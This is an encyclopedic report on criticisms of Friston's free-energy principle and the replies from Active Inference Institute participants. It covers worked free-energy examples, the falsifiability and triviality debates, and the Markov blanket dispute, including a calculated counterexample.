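# Criticisms of the free-energy principle and how the Active Inference Institute's participants have answered them

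## The free-energy principle and what the Institute does with it

The free-energy principle is a mathematical claim that any system maintaining a boundary with its surroundings over time can be described as minimizing a quantity called variational free energy. This is roughly equivalent to describing the system as if it were inferring the causes of its sensory states. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed the principle in the 2000s as an account of the brain. He and his collaborators later extended it to cells, organisms and, in some versions, anything that persists. Active inference is a family of models developed alongside the principle. An agent in such a model perceives, learns and acts by Bayesian inference, and the model represents its goals as observations the agent expects to make. The Active Inference Institute, a volunteer-led nonprofit registered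 in Delaware, teaches and promotes both.

Philosophers, physicists and machine-learning researchers have criticized parts of the free-energy principle. Much of the argument depends on what variational free energy is, and the easiest way to understand it is to compute it for a case small enough to do by hand.

### Variational free energy in a small example

The starting point is a generative model, a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. Suppose the hidden cause *s* is whether it rained overnight and the observation *o* is whether the ground is wet. The model gives rain a prior probability of 0.2. It gives wet ground a probability of 0.9 if it rained and 0.1 if it didn't, since a sprinkler may have been on. The probability of rain and wet ground is then 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability of no rain and wet ground is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the total probability of wet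 ground is 0.26.

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the generative model gives to an observation. For wet ground it is −ln 0.26, or 1.35 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A system can have high surprise in this technical sense without feeling anything.

Bayes' rule gives the correct belief after seeing the wet ground: the probability of rain is 0.18/0.26, about 0.69. An agent may of course believe something else. Write its beliefs as *q(s)*, and variational free energy is

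F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The last term is surprise. The KL term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the agent's beliefs are from the exact Bayesian ones. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so F can never fall below surprise. If the agent looks at the wet ground and keeps its belief in rain at 0.2, F is 1.86. At a belief of 0.5, F is 1.43, and at the exact posterior of 0.69 it reaches its minimum of 1.35. F rises again if the agent becomes too confident, reaching 1.71 when it is certain of rain.

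The agent can't use that version of the formula directly, because it contains the posterior that the agent is trying to find. But the same quantity also equals the average, under the agent's beliefs, of ln q(s) − ln p(o,s), which needs only the joint probabilities 0.18 and 0.08. With the belief at 0.2, the sum is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.18) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.08), which again comes to 1.86. This saves no work when there are only two possible causes. With thirty yes-or-no causes, though, an exact calculation of surprise may have to sum over about a billion combinations, while an agent that restricts itself to simple beliefs can reduce F without doing that sum. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use the quantity for this reason, mostly under another name (with the sign flipped, it is the "evidence lower bound"), and they can do so without taking any view on what living things are.

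Changing its beliefs only lets an agent close the gap between F and surprise. To lower surprise itself, it has to get a different observation. The philosopher Wanja Wiese writes in *Cybernetics and the free-energy principle* that perception tightens the bound and action reduces free energy further. In the example, the model gives dry ground a probability of 0.74, so an agent that moves to a dry spot has a surprise of 0.30 nats, well below any free energy it could reach by revising its beliefs on wet ground. The model's expectations also encode the agent's goals. A modeller who wants an agent to keep its feet dry writes a model in which the agent expects dry ground, and uses a related score, expected free energy, for planning ahead.

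### A principle, a framework and a set of theories

People use "the free-energy principle" and "active inference" loosely, and three different things tend to travel under the two names.

The free-energy principle itself is a mathematical claim. If a system has a Markov blanket and meets some further conditions, it can be described as minimizing variational free energy. A Markov blanket is a boundary made up of variables that, once known, make the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside. To assess the claim, one checks the derivation and then asks which real systems meet the conditions. An experiment on rats could provide evidence about whether rats meet them, but it couldn't refute the theorem.

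Active inference is a modelling framework. The rain model is an example of its simplest kind, and writing it down doesn't commit anyone to a view about brains. Like regression, the framework is better judged by whether its models fit data, predict better than the alternatives and are worth the effort of building than by whether it is true.

A process theory is a testable proposal about how a particular system, such as a brain, carries out the inference. The best-known one is predictive coding, in which, roughly, higher areas of the brain send predictions down and lower areas send back the errors. Predictive coding could be wrong, and the evidence for it may be thin. A review whose abstract the Active Inference Institute posted with one of its videos found modest support for it and noted that some of the positive results also fit rival accounts in which signals simply run forward. The principle's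 mathematics would be unaffected if the brain turned out to work some other way, so it can't be used as evidence for predictive coding.

The Institute's own descriptions don't distinguish between these. In *The Active Inference Institute and Active Inference Ecosystem*, a report by the Institute's officers and contributors, Aguirre, Boik and colleagues (2023) introduce active inference as an approach to modelling cognition, then in the next sentence as a mathematical description of how complex systems organize themselves, and a little later as a bridge to designing artificial intelligence. The Active Inference Institute (2024) went further in the second version of the document, writing that active inference characterizes all systems, "from elementary particles to planetary ecosystems", as agents. That sentence was published with the drafters' queries still in it. They had not settled whether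 to limit the claim to "information processing" systems, or to systems "of interacting components". This may be only a slip in what the Institute calls a work in progress. Still, a critic would ask the same question, because a claim about systems that process information is open to quite different objections from a claim about everything.

Aguirre and colleagues rightly warn that scholars from different fields may read the same terms differently and build the error into later research without noticing. They recommend teaching people from every background and standardizing the vocabulary, which together make up much of the Institute's work.

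### From a team project to an institute

The organization began in 2020 as a small team that shared an interest in active inference and published a paper on applying it to teamwork. The team held its first livestream that July. It became the Active Inference Lab in 2021 and the Active Inference Institute, a Delaware nonprofit, in mid-2022. The US government recognized the Institute as a tax-exempt charity in 2024. According to the Institute's account of that year, volunteers still did all the work, and it had begun to receive philanthropic money, which was paying for some software.

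The Institute's most visible products are its livestreams, which are mostly long conversations with researchers about a paper or a model. It had made more than 700 by April 2026. Since 2022 it has also run textbook groups. By late 2024, seven cohorts had worked through the first book, *Active Inference* by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston. In 2026 the Institute added Sanjeev Namjoshi's textbook for engineers, and a group meets weekly to read it. Few universities teach this material as a course, so for many learners the groups are a practical way to start studying it.

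The vocabulary project is the Active Inference Ontology, a structured list of terms that the Institute wants to connect to a general-purpose formal ontology to reveal gaps and inconsistencies. Fellowships came last, in 2024, and recognize people who have already contributed through publications and talks. There were five research fellows by that November. The Institute also holds an annual symposium, which had more than 45 presenters in November 2025, according to the Institute's *November 2025 Newsletter*.

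Aguirre and colleagues hope that people will one day speak of "active inference" as commonly as they now speak of "machine learning", because the framework will have proved useful in many fields. The term is still far from that common. They searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, and counted 103 items for "active inference" in 2022, out of about 1.77 million publications. Most machine-learning research appears outside PubMed, so the count understates the field, though probably not by enough to change that conclusion.

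In 2026 the Institute added a section called "Rigor" to its home page, promising to move "beyond demonstration to falsifiable empirical testing". The section also names benchmarking against alternative frameworks, adversarial collaboration, and honesty about the theory's scope and limitations. This text comes from a copy of the page that a third-party site stored in April, under the title *An open-science institute for adaptive systems across minds, machines, and complex systems*. The Institute announced a new website in its *June 2026 Newsletter*, so the wording may have changed since.

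The list is good but demanding. In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. The field already has one, INTREPID, which tests an active inference account of consciousness, with Friston leading its side, against integrated information theory and neurorepresentationalism (University of Amsterdam, *INTREPID*). *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson et al., 2025) states the hypothesis at stake, that active inference is necessary for changes in what a person is conscious of. This is a process theory in the full sense, because an experiment could contradict it. But academic researchers direct INTREPID. For benchmarking within the Institute's own circle, the Active Inference Institute's *February 2025 Newsletter* reports a science-fair project in which students built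 a small reinforcement-learning agent to compare with their active inference agent, which is not enough to meet the pledge.

### Participants, and the company VERSES

Aguirre and colleagues use "participants" for more or less anyone who engages with the Institute and contributes to it, which could include a student who joined a single reading group. That definition is too broad for deciding which replies to the critics to attribute to the Institute. This report counts only officers, board members, advisers, fellows and volunteers as participants, and treats a researcher who joined one livestream to discuss a paper as a guest.

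Even the narrow sense covers very different degrees of involvement. The officers run the Institute. The Scientific Advisory Board is made up of outside experts who give guidance but have no management role, so an adviser's paper is evidence of what that adviser thinks and hardly an official position. The Institute announced a board of 33 advisers for 2026, but its *January 2026 Newsletter* does not list their names.

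Three of the people who have argued most for these ideas have had ties both to the Institute and to VERSES, a Vancouver company that tried to build commercial AI on active inference. Friston is one of the Institute's five legal founding members and sat on its advisory boards for 2022, 2023 and 2024. In June 2026 the Institute still described him as affiliated. He also joined VERSES as chief scientist, and told CDO Magazine that this was the kind of ending to his academic career he had hoped for. On 18 June 2026 VERSES AI (2026) announced that it would stop AI research and development, citing limited capital, market conditions, the state of its product and the time it would take to earn revenue. In the same announcement it accepted Friston's resignation. He has another commercial interest in the field as a co-founder of Stanhope AI, a London start-up, according to its investor Paladin Capital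 Group.

Maxwell Ramstead advised the Institute in 2023 and 2024. He was director of research at VERSES when Friston arrived and later became senior director. The Pari Center noted for a 2024 event that he also held an honorary fellowship at University College London, where he worked with Friston. Mahault Albarracin taught on the Institute's 2023 course for social scientists and joined its advisory board in 2024. She became a research fellow in March 2026, and the Institute's *March 2026 Newsletter* announced her project to set up a multi-university consortium on AI alignment. In 2025 she was director of research strategy and product integration at VERSES, according to the company's *Reflections on International Workshop on Active Inference 2025*.

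Because of these ties, a reply from an Institute adviser, a paper from the VERSES laboratory and a defence by the principle's inventor may all come from the same person. This doesn't make the arguments wrong, but a reader who counts them as three independent sources will overestimate the agreement.

### What is in dispute

Critics have asked whether the principle is falsifiable. The review *Prediction in action* reports the related complaint that distinct, falsifiable predictions are hard to derive from active inference. If the critics are right, the mathematics would still hold, but it would give no reason to prefer one model of a brain or a company to another. The Institute could continue to promise falsifiable tests of particular process theories, but it could no longer present a successful test as support for the principle, or rely on the principle when a process theory failed.

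The argument about Markov blankets is over whether the boundary between a system and its environment exists in the system itself or only in the model. If it exists only in the model, the Institute's statement that every system acts to preserve its distinction from its environment is not a discovery about systems. Modellers would lose very little, because they could still use the boundary to simplify calculations. Extending the principle from cells to firms and ecosystems would be harder to justify, because someone would have to defend each boundary separately.

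In practice, the Institute perhaps has the most to lose in artificial intelligence. Active inference could be a fine theory of animals and still produce worse machines than the methods engineers already use. Aguirre and colleagues base their comparison with machine learning on demonstrated usefulness, so theorems about boundaries can't make up for a lack of it.

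## Is the principle untestable or trivial?

Critics often call the free-energy principle both unfalsifiable and tautological, but these are different complaints. The first is that no observation could count against the principle. The second is that anything derived from it could have been derived without it. Only the first applies to Pythagoras' theorem, since nobody can refute it by measuring triangles, but surveyors would be much worse off without it. Even if the free-energy principle can't be refuted, as its inventor agrees, showing that it is trivial takes a further argument.

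The 2025 preprint *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* makes both charges in their strongest form. It calls the principle "fundamentally unscientific" and describes active inference as ordinary feedback control under a new name. It argues that supporters treat every outcome as evidence in their favour and have yet to produce a new, testable prediction about brains or behaviour that they didn't fit to the facts afterwards. It urges neuroscientists to retire the principle at once.

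The dark room problem illustrates the complaint about outcomes. If organisms minimize surprise, why don't they find a dark, quiet room and stay there? Martin Fortier and Daniel Friedman put a version of this to Karl Friston in a 2018 interview, *Of woodlice and men*. They cited psychologists who had found that people most enjoy pictures that are hard to make out at first and then become clear. Friston answered that the first thing anyone does in a dark room is turn on the light, because this resolves uncertainty and so lowers expected free energy. That is reasonable, but people also lie in the dark for eight hours a night, and a modeller can accommodate that just as easily by having the agent expect darkness at bedtime. People's behaviour in dark rooms can count against a model only if the modeller fixes the model's preferences before observing that behaviour.

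### The comparison with least action

Friston concedes that the principle is untestable. In the same interview, he said that it cannot be falsified, any more than Hamilton's principle in physics can, and that calling a framework falsifiable is a "category error". He added that the claim "a hypothesis is falsifiable" is itself unfalsifiable. That doesn't undermine the demand for falsifiability, because whether a claim is testable is a question of logic, which nobody expects an experiment to settle. His more serious suggestion was to ask how much evidence a hypothesis has compared with its rivals, rather than whether it is falsifiable.

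This reply is older than the Institute. Friedman was then a biologist at Stanford and became an Institute officer later. The Institute's participants have mostly given Friston opportunities to make the reply himself. In June 2021 he told Friedman and other members of the Active Inference Lab, as the Institute was then called, that the principle is "neither right or wrong" (transcript in Friston, Douglass and colleagues, 2021, *1st Applied Active Inference Symposium*). Friedman called this an excellent answer and went on to the next question. Friston made the same comparison when Tony Sobrado interviewed him in *If I Exist I Have Adapted*, describing the principle as a tool or method.

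A one-kilogram ball thrown straight up and caught a second later illustrates the physics. For any path the ball might take, the action is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the whole flight. With gravity rounded to 10 m/s², the ball's real path peaks at 1.25 metres and has an action of about −4.2 joule-seconds. A path of the same shape that peaks at 2.5 metres has an action of zero, and so does a ball that never leaves the hand. The real path has the lowest action of all paths that start and end in the hand a second apart.

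Suppose someone times a one-second flight and measures a peak of 0.2 metres. The measurement refutes the particular formula they used, which physicists call a Lagrangian, but not the principle of least action. They may be on the Moon, in which case they should use a weaker gravity when calculating potential energy. In Friston's version of the argument, the generative model takes the Lagrangian's place. He told the Lab that as soon as a researcher commits to a generative model for a particular animal or person, there is a falsifiable hypothesis, because the researcher could have picked the wrong model.

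This works as a defence of the mathematics, but people also use the principle's name for claims that aren't mathematics. Colombo and Wright (2018), in *First principles in the life sciences*, noted that it had been called a "postulate", an "unfalsifiable principle", a "natural law" and an "imperative". Unlike a theorem, a natural law can be false. The claim that every living thing minimizes free energy is about living things, so supporters can't protect it from evidence by pointing out that nobody falsifies theorems.

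In 2021 the philosopher Mel Andrews argued that the formalism is a set of mathematical tools, neither true nor false, and that it has no empirical content until someone maps its variables onto processes that can be measured or inferred. On this view, critics who try to refute the formalism are mistaken because it contains no claim to refute. Supporters who treat the existence of a model as knowledge about nature are also mistaken, and Andrews calls this a "category error". Friston uses the same phrase but attributes the error to the people asking for falsification.

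In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022), Maxwell Ramstead, the mathematician Dalton Sakthivadivel and Friston answered the general charge of confusing a map with its territory. As the title suggests, they regard the charge itself as a fallacy. The paper came out of the VERSES laboratory, but given Friston's and Ramstead's ties to the Institute, it is about as close as the Institute's participants have come to a formal reply. Whether or not the charge is fair, a modeller still has to match the variables to something in the animal before the mathematics can explain what the animal does.

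### Is it a good principle?

At the 2021 symposium Friston credited the comparison with physics to Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher who had worked on the theory himself. Millidge's own discussion, from 2020, is much less favorable to the principle. He invented a rival to least action, the "principle of prime action", according to which every particle moves so as to make its action a prime number. Given any motion, a physicist could presumably construct a Lagrangian that makes this true. So no observation can refute prime action either, yet it is obviously worthless, which means that being unfalsifiable in the same way as least action does not count in the free-energy principle's favor.

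Millidge considered least action better than prime action partly because its Lagrangians are short and simple, while those for prime action would probably be hideous. In theory, one could measure this by the length of the computer program needed to write down the laws of the universe under each principle. Least action has also been very fruitful. Physicists used it to unify classical mechanics, which already existed, and then extended it to quantum mechanics and field theory. It also gave them Noether's theorem, which links each continuous symmetry of a system to a conserved quantity. Millidge could not point to an established field that the free-energy principle had unified in a comparable way. He credited it with process theories such as active inference, and thought it would be a significant win if brains turned out to work like that, but in 2020 he found it too early to say.

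He also thought evidence could bear on the principle, because which real systems meet the theorem's conditions is an empirical question. Taken literally, probably none do, since every animal ages and dies. That might not matter. Astronomers get a planet's orbit nearly right by treating the planet as a point mass, although it isn't one. But nobody knew whether the free-energy principle would also remain approximately correct when its conditions were slightly violated. If it doesn't, the theorem is still true but can't be used to explain brains, which would be about as bad for neuroscientists as a refutation.

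### What can be derived without it

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety, makes the best-known case for triviality in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, a LessWrong post that he has revised several times since 2023. He accepts that the cortex predicts incoming sensations and learns from its errors, which he thinks is uncontroversial among neuroscientists, but he objects to the principle as a grand theory of the whole brain. He writes that because the principle is a tautology, he is entitled never to think about it, since whatever follows from it also follows from its premises. He takes those premises to be roughly that a thing regulates itself and holds together.

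Byrnes recognizes that calling the principle a tautology isn't a sufficient criticism, because the same criticism would apply to all of mathematics. Noether's theorem is a tautology in the same sense, but a physicist who tries to prove that a molecule drifting in empty space keeps its angular momentum, without mentioning the theorem, ends up writing out most of the theorem's proof. By contrast, Byrnes says that he has found every concrete claim he has met about the brain's algorithms easier to discuss without mentioning free energy.

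He also suggests testing any claim that the principle implies organisms do X by trying to imagine a very simple self-maintaining organism that doesn't do X. For example, an agent is often said to learn a model of its environment in order to minimize free energy. But an organism that evolved in a perfectly uniform environment would have nothing to learn, and the principle would still apply to it. So the learning can't follow from the principle alone and must depend on some extra assumption about the animal, which might be wrong.

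The choice of free energy raises a similar doubt. The argument from survival is that lasting systems avoid surprising states, and variational free energy is of interest because it is never smaller than surprise, but many other quantities share that property. In the wet-ground example, surprise was 1.35 nats, and an agent that kept its belief in rain at 0.2 had a free energy of 1.86. Adding twice the gap to surprise, instead of once, gives 2.38. This alternative quantity is also never below surprise and is also smallest at the exact Bayesian belief. The reason to prefer free energy is that an agent can calculate it without already knowing that exact belief. This is a good reason if something is doing the calculation, but it is hard to see why it should matter for a system that we merely describe as if it were calculating.

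Byrnes uses a thermostat to make a more practical version of the complaint. Active inference can describe a thermostat as predicting a constant temperature and making the prediction come true. Suppose an engineer connects two thermostats to one heater so that it runs only when the room is colder than both settings. Anyone who thinks of the thermostats as feedback controllers can work out that the room will settle near the lower setting. Byrnes bets that people who think in terms of prediction would struggle, and that even specialists in active inference would fall back on ordinary control theory. He also dislikes using "prediction" for both a thermostat and a weather-forecasting supercomputer, because only the supercomputer's forecasts change when they turn out wrong.

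These criticisms are a challenge to name one claim about the brain that is easier to reach with the principle than without it. They don't prove that the principle is useless to everybody.

### The reply to Byrnes

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, also on LessWrong, responds to that challenge and to his other points. It comes from the wider community rather than the Institute. Its main example is DishBrain, an experiment in which neurons grown on an array of electrodes steered the paddle in a simulated game of Pong and appeared to improve within five minutes. The reply's author thinks this is hard to explain without active inference, but admitted in the comments to having only skimmed the DishBrain paper beyond its abstract. The example doesn't meet the challenge, because the author also allowed that one could equally well describe the neurons as doing a form of reinforcement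 learning (learning from reward).

The answers on generality are better. Byrnes argued that a principle true of bacteria is a poor starting point for understanding human brains. The reply treats this generality as a strength because it provides a common vocabulary for agents of very different designs, including AI systems not yet built. Generality isn't a fault in itself, since energy conservation also holds for bacteria and brains and rules out a great deal in both. Byrnes needs to show that the free-energy principle rules out very little, and his uniform-environment example goes some way towards showing this.

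On thermostats, the author replies that control theory suits engineered machines but is less complete for brains or trained neural networks, which nobody designed. Byrnes also thinks it is a mistake to lump perception and action together, because the brain must run them on at least partly different algorithms. The author agrees that they may be separate but argues for studying the combined system too. Both replies seem fair. The author's answer to the complaint about two kinds of prediction is weaker, since it points to a philosophical literature that the author admits to barely understanding.

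The recent mathematics, as the reply presents it, connects a system's internal states with beliefs about its surroundings over the same stretch of time. An agent with goals also needs beliefs about the future, and the author, despite defending the principle, does not think anyone has convincingly derived those from it. The author says much of the literature "papers over" this step, and therefore prefers to treat active inference as a theory inspired by the principle, with assumptions about goals added by hand. If that is right, Byrnes is largely right about the principle, and active inference needs its own evidence. The author also considers active inference "doomed" in the long run as a general theory of agency, because real agents often can't fit all their beliefs into one consistent probability distribution. It might still be useful, as Newtonian mechanics is.

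In December 2024 Byrnes added an objection about those goals, which is that people can want one thing and expect another. Someone who buys a lottery ticket, for example, wants to win but is fairly sure of losing. A modeller can answer that "expect" is a technical term here, much like "surprise". But then the agent needs one set of expectations for what it wants and another for what it thinks will happen, and the theory's appeal was supposed to be that it needed only one.

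### What a failed prediction would refute

*The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* goes too far in denying that there are testable predictions. Friston gave one in the 2018 interview, crediting it to the neuroscientist Stewart Shipp. If the brain does predictive coding, no single cell of the kind thought to carry expectations and errors should send messages both up and down the cortical hierarchy at the same time. Anatomists can test this by looking for cells that do.

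The review *Prediction in action* collects more predictions and compares them with those of rival theories of planning, decision-making and movement. When two options have equal payoffs but one would teach the chooser more, an active inference agent takes the informative one, while an agent that cares only about the payoff has no reason to prefer either. A reinforcement learner with a built-in bonus for curiosity would also take the informative option, so even this test needs careful interpretation. Another prediction is that the brain must dampen sensory signals before a movement can start, presumably because those signals would otherwise keep indicating that the limb is at rest. *Prediction in action* describes the evidence as "fragmentary", largely because few researchers had designed their studies to tell the theories apart.

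The INTREPID collaboration was set up to do that for consciousness. Robinson et al. use an illusion called motion-induced blindness, in which a stationary picture, here a face, vanishes from awareness while a pattern rotates across the screen. Participants press a button when the face disappears, and a cue follows. In the active condition, they then look at where the face was. In the passive condition, they keep their eyes still while the whole display moves, replaying an eye movement recorded earlier, so that the eye receives the same input in both conditions. They press again when the face comes back. A second experiment removes the face as the participant's gaze approaches it and measures how close the gaze must come before people notice the face. The team plans to test 55 people, with one laboratory in Melbourne and a second, impartial one in Jena. Data collection was under way when the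 protocol appeared in December 2025.

If active inference is necessary for changes in conscious content, the face should return sooner in the active condition. Robinson et al., who include Friston, commit themselves to treating no difference, or a slower return, as strong evidence against the theory, which puts it at real risk. A faster return would favour active inference only modestly, because supporters of the two rival theories predict either no difference or a difference in the same direction, with less confidence. The rivals are integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's causal structure, and neurorepresentationalism, which ties it to the brain's best account of its present input.

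The theory also has a loophole, because it counts shifts of attention as active inference. Robinson et al. accept that it may be impossible to stop active inference completely without making a person unconscious, so they test the weaker prediction that less active inference should slow a change in awareness. If someone found a change in awareness without attention in the everyday sense, supporters could still answer that attention in their broader sense was present.

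The consortium's other experiments may not help separate active inference from its nearest rival, neurorepresentationalism. In *Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics* (2025), both theories give background neural activity a role in consciousness that integrated information theory does not. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) mainly tests integrated information theory. The consortium will combine all the results in one Bayesian comparison, using the predictions that each side registered in advance.

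If the face returned no sooner when people looked for it, that would refute this account of consciousness without affecting the free-energy principle. Friston told Fortier and Friedman that several process theories had already fared badly against the evidence, including proposals that the brain draws random samples from its beliefs, and he did not count this against the principle. The obvious way for modellers to keep the Institute's 2026 pledge of falsifiable testing is to publish the whole generative model, including preferences, before they collect any data. The Institute's ontology might help with this. At the 2021 symposium, Friedman told Friston he hoped its logic would one day let people check whether an active inference model was complete.

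## Do Markov blankets mark real boundaries?

The free-energy principle's theorem is about systems with a Markov blanket, so anyone who applies it to a cell or a company has to say where the blanket is. Formally, a set of variables is a blanket if

p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

Someone who knows the blanket variables learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside, or vice versa. The equation contains only probabilities, with no terms for membranes or even for space.

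The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as part of a method for reasoning under uncertainty. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, illustrate the idea with a version of his burglar alarm example. A burglar, a cat or a power surge can set off the alarm. A neighbour, John, phones when he hears it, though his tinnitus sometimes makes him phone when it is silent. The blanket around John's call consists of the alarm and the tinnitus. If you know the state of both, learning about the burglar or the cat doesn't change the odds that John will call. The alarm and the tinnitus do not form a physical boundary around the call.

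### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues call this kind of blanket, which exists only in a model, a "Pearl blanket", and compare it to the contour lines on a map. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. They argue that supporters of the free-energy principle moved from the first to the second without noticing, and then used the result to settle old questions about where minds and organisms end.

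They trace the slide largely to a simulation Karl Friston published in 2013. Particles drift in a thick fluid and affect each other only at short range, and a third of them exert no electrochemical force on the rest. Once the particles had formed a blob, Friston drew up a table of which ones affected which electrochemically. He took the eight most densely connected particles as the internal states and traced the blanket around them. The blanket looks like a cell membrane on screen because the forces are short-range, so the particles that affect the eight must be close to them. The table left out the simulation's Newtonian forces, and a different threshold for counting a connection would have produced a different blanket.

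Their knee-jerk example is harder to answer. A doctor's hammer can make neurons in a patient's spine fire, and so can a command from the patient's brain. Under Pearl's rule, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and any other direct causes of those effects. If the brain's command is the internal state, the hammer is another direct cause of the spinal firing, so it belongs to the patient's blanket. In Friston's scheme it would even count as one of the patient's sensory states. Treating the spinal neurons as internal too doesn't remove the hammer from the blanket, which would also include anyone who moves the leg by kicking it.

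A modeller can exclude the hammer from the blanket by adding the tendon and muscle that lie between it and the neurons, but then the patient's boundary has moved only because the diagram is more detailed. Researchers usually choose the simplest diagram that fits the data, and that choice depends on what they measured and wanted to know. This doesn't make boundaries arbitrary, since one that appeared in nearly every reasonable model of a cell would be a good candidate for a real boundary. But the evidence for it would come from comparing models, not from the definition of a Markov blanket.

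Bruineberg and colleagues separate two research programmes that correspond to the two kinds of blanket. In "inference with a model", a scientist or an organism uses a model to infer hidden causes, and blankets simplify the calculation. In "inference within a model", the organism is itself part of the network, and the blanket is its actual boundary. This leaves supporters with a dilemma, because Pearl blankets are sound mathematics but cannot settle questions about the limits of the mind, while Friston blankets could do so only with extra premises about how the mathematics matches the world. All the interesting conclusions may turn out to come from those premises.

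One possible reply is that only blankets around systems that minimize free energy mark real boundaries, but far too many systems meet that condition. Manuel Baltieri, one of the four authors, had already shown with two colleagues that even a Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine, can be described as minimizing free energy. The reply also seems circular, because identifying a system that minimizes free energy requires first dividing it into internal, external and blanket states.

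### What each side conceded

The journal printed 35 commentaries with the article. Maxwell Ramstead replied that there is only one kind of blanket, a statement of conditional independence that people use in different modelling contexts. Bruineberg and colleagues class his position as full-blown instrumentalism, meaning that he treats the blanket as a tool and does not claim that it exists. In 2019 Ramstead, Friston and two co-authors had written: "The claims we are making about the boundaries of cognitive systems are ontological". The 2022 position is easier to defend, but it drops the ontological claim that made the 2019 one exciting.

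Friston's commentary is harder to classify. He wrote that Pearl and Friston blankets are both just Markov blankets in the usual sense, then asked whether the free-energy principle uses them in an ontological sense and answered "Yes." He also granted that there are many ways of carving nature at its joints. He and his co-authors had earlier written more bluntly that any coupled system has a vast number of possible partitions and that they did not pretend any was unique. That concedes much of the argument from modelling choices, because if a brain has a vast number of blankets, finding one can't tell us where the mind stops.

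Anil Seth, Tomasz Korbak and Alexander Tschantz proposed a continuum from literalism (the world is made of blankets) through various kinds of realism to instrumentalism. Bruineberg and colleagues liked this and admitted that their own three-way division was perhaps too strict. They objected only to placing Pearl blankets at one end and Friston blankets at the other, since a researcher can use a statistical tool to find something real, or treat a supposed boundary as a convenient fiction. They also said they had never meant to rule out moderate realism. But they still answered "a resounding no" when asking whether the two kinds of blanket are the same, because a Friston blanket includes assumptions about how a system changes over time that Pearl's definition doesn't contain.

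The philosopher Wanja Wiese offered the most useful defence. He granted, for the sake of argument, that the principle can't determine where a system ends, but pointed out that most theories of mind assume a boundary too. On his account, the principle adds a second description of whatever is inside the boundary, as beliefs about whatever is outside. This defence protects much philosophical work on consciousness and life, but it doesn't help anyone who hoped to use blankets to decide whether a notebook is part of its owner's mind.

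*On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, revised 2025) argues that the principle is a model of systems that themselves behave like models, so talk of a "map" in the territory is part of the theory's subject, not a confusion. This is a fair answer to the objection that calling an organism a model of its environment is incoherent. But even if an organism is a kind of map, a researcher still has to find its edge, and the argument doesn't remove the hammer from the patient's blanket.

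### A go-between that isn't a blanket

Mathematicians dispute whether the blankets exist even in a model. Much of the literature relied on the argument that if the outside affects the inside only through a go-between, such as the senses, then the go-between is a blanket. The following three-variable calculation, which is this report's own, shows that this is false.

Let *e* be external, *b* the supposed blanket and *i* internal, in a one-way chain:

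de/dt = −e + noise

db/dt = e − b + noise

di/dt = b − i + noise

Each variable decays at a unit rate and receives its own independent noise, with variance 2 per unit of time. At steady state, the rate of change of each variance and covariance is zero. The covariance of *e* and *b*, for example, changes at the rate var(e) − 2cov(e,b). Since var(e) is 1 at steady state, cov(e,b) is 0.5. The same method gives 1.5 for var(b), 0.875 for cov(b,i) and 0.25 for cov(e,i).

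These variables follow a joint normal distribution, so *e* and *i* are independent given *b* only if cov(e,i) equals cov(e,b) × cov(b,i) / var(b). That product is 0.5 × 0.875 / 1.5, or 0.29, but the actual covariance is 0.25. So *b* is not a blanket, even though *e* never acts directly on *i*, because *i* reflects earlier values of *b*. If *i* is high, *b* was probably high a moment ago, so a high value of *b* now is weaker evidence that *e* is high now.

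If neighbours in the chain instead push on each other equally, with a strength of 0.5 in each direction, cov(e,b) and cov(b,i) are both 1 and var(b) is 2. Independence of *e* and *i* given *b* then requires cov(e,i) to be 1 × 1 / 2 = 0.5, which it is, so *b* is a blanket. This is due to the symmetry rather than the weaker coupling, because a one-way chain with a strength of 0.5 still fails (cov(e,i) is 0.063 against a required 0.066).

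Living things are mostly in the first situation. The sun warms a lizard, for example, but the lizard has no noticeable effect on the sun. In a general analysis of simple linear systems in 2021, Miguel Aguilera, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley similarly found that the principle's conditions held only in a narrow range of cases, which lacked the asymmetries between perception and action that one expects in an organism. They also concluded that the free-energy description can be uninformative about what any single agent does, because it follows the average over many copies of a system.

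Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai had made the first thorough technical criticism earlier that year. They showed that different papers had used non-equivalent definitions of a Markov blanket. They also gave counterexamples to a central step in the original derivation, the step meant to show that a system with a blanket looks as if it is inferring what lies outside. They did not claim to have ruled out the general idea.

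Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied by narrowing the theory's scope. In a passage that Bruineberg and colleagues quote, they say that the principle applies only to blankets that arise when external states don't act directly on internal or active ones. This excludes Biehl's example but not the one-way chain above, which has that structure and still lacks a blanket. Friston and his co-authors then proposed a "sparse coupling conjecture" to address this problem, but they removed it from the second version of a 2022 paper. Conor Heins and Da Costa answered Aguilera and colleagues more directly. They accepted that sparse coupling doesn't guarantee a blanket and worked out when it does for systems whose steady state is a normal distribution. This was an advance, but it turned something the theory had taken for granted into a condition that must be checked for each system.

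### Weaker blankets and moving ones

The failure in the one-way chain is small, with a correlation of about −0.04 remaining between *e* and *i* once *b* is known. In 2022 Sakthivadivel argued that this leftover dependence tends to become negligible in systems with many dimensions and sparse connections, and he called the result a weak Markov blanket. Brains do have many dimensions. But an approximate blanket helps only if the rest of the theorem also holds approximately, a concern Millidge raised in 2020, and small dependences between many pairs of variables could add up.

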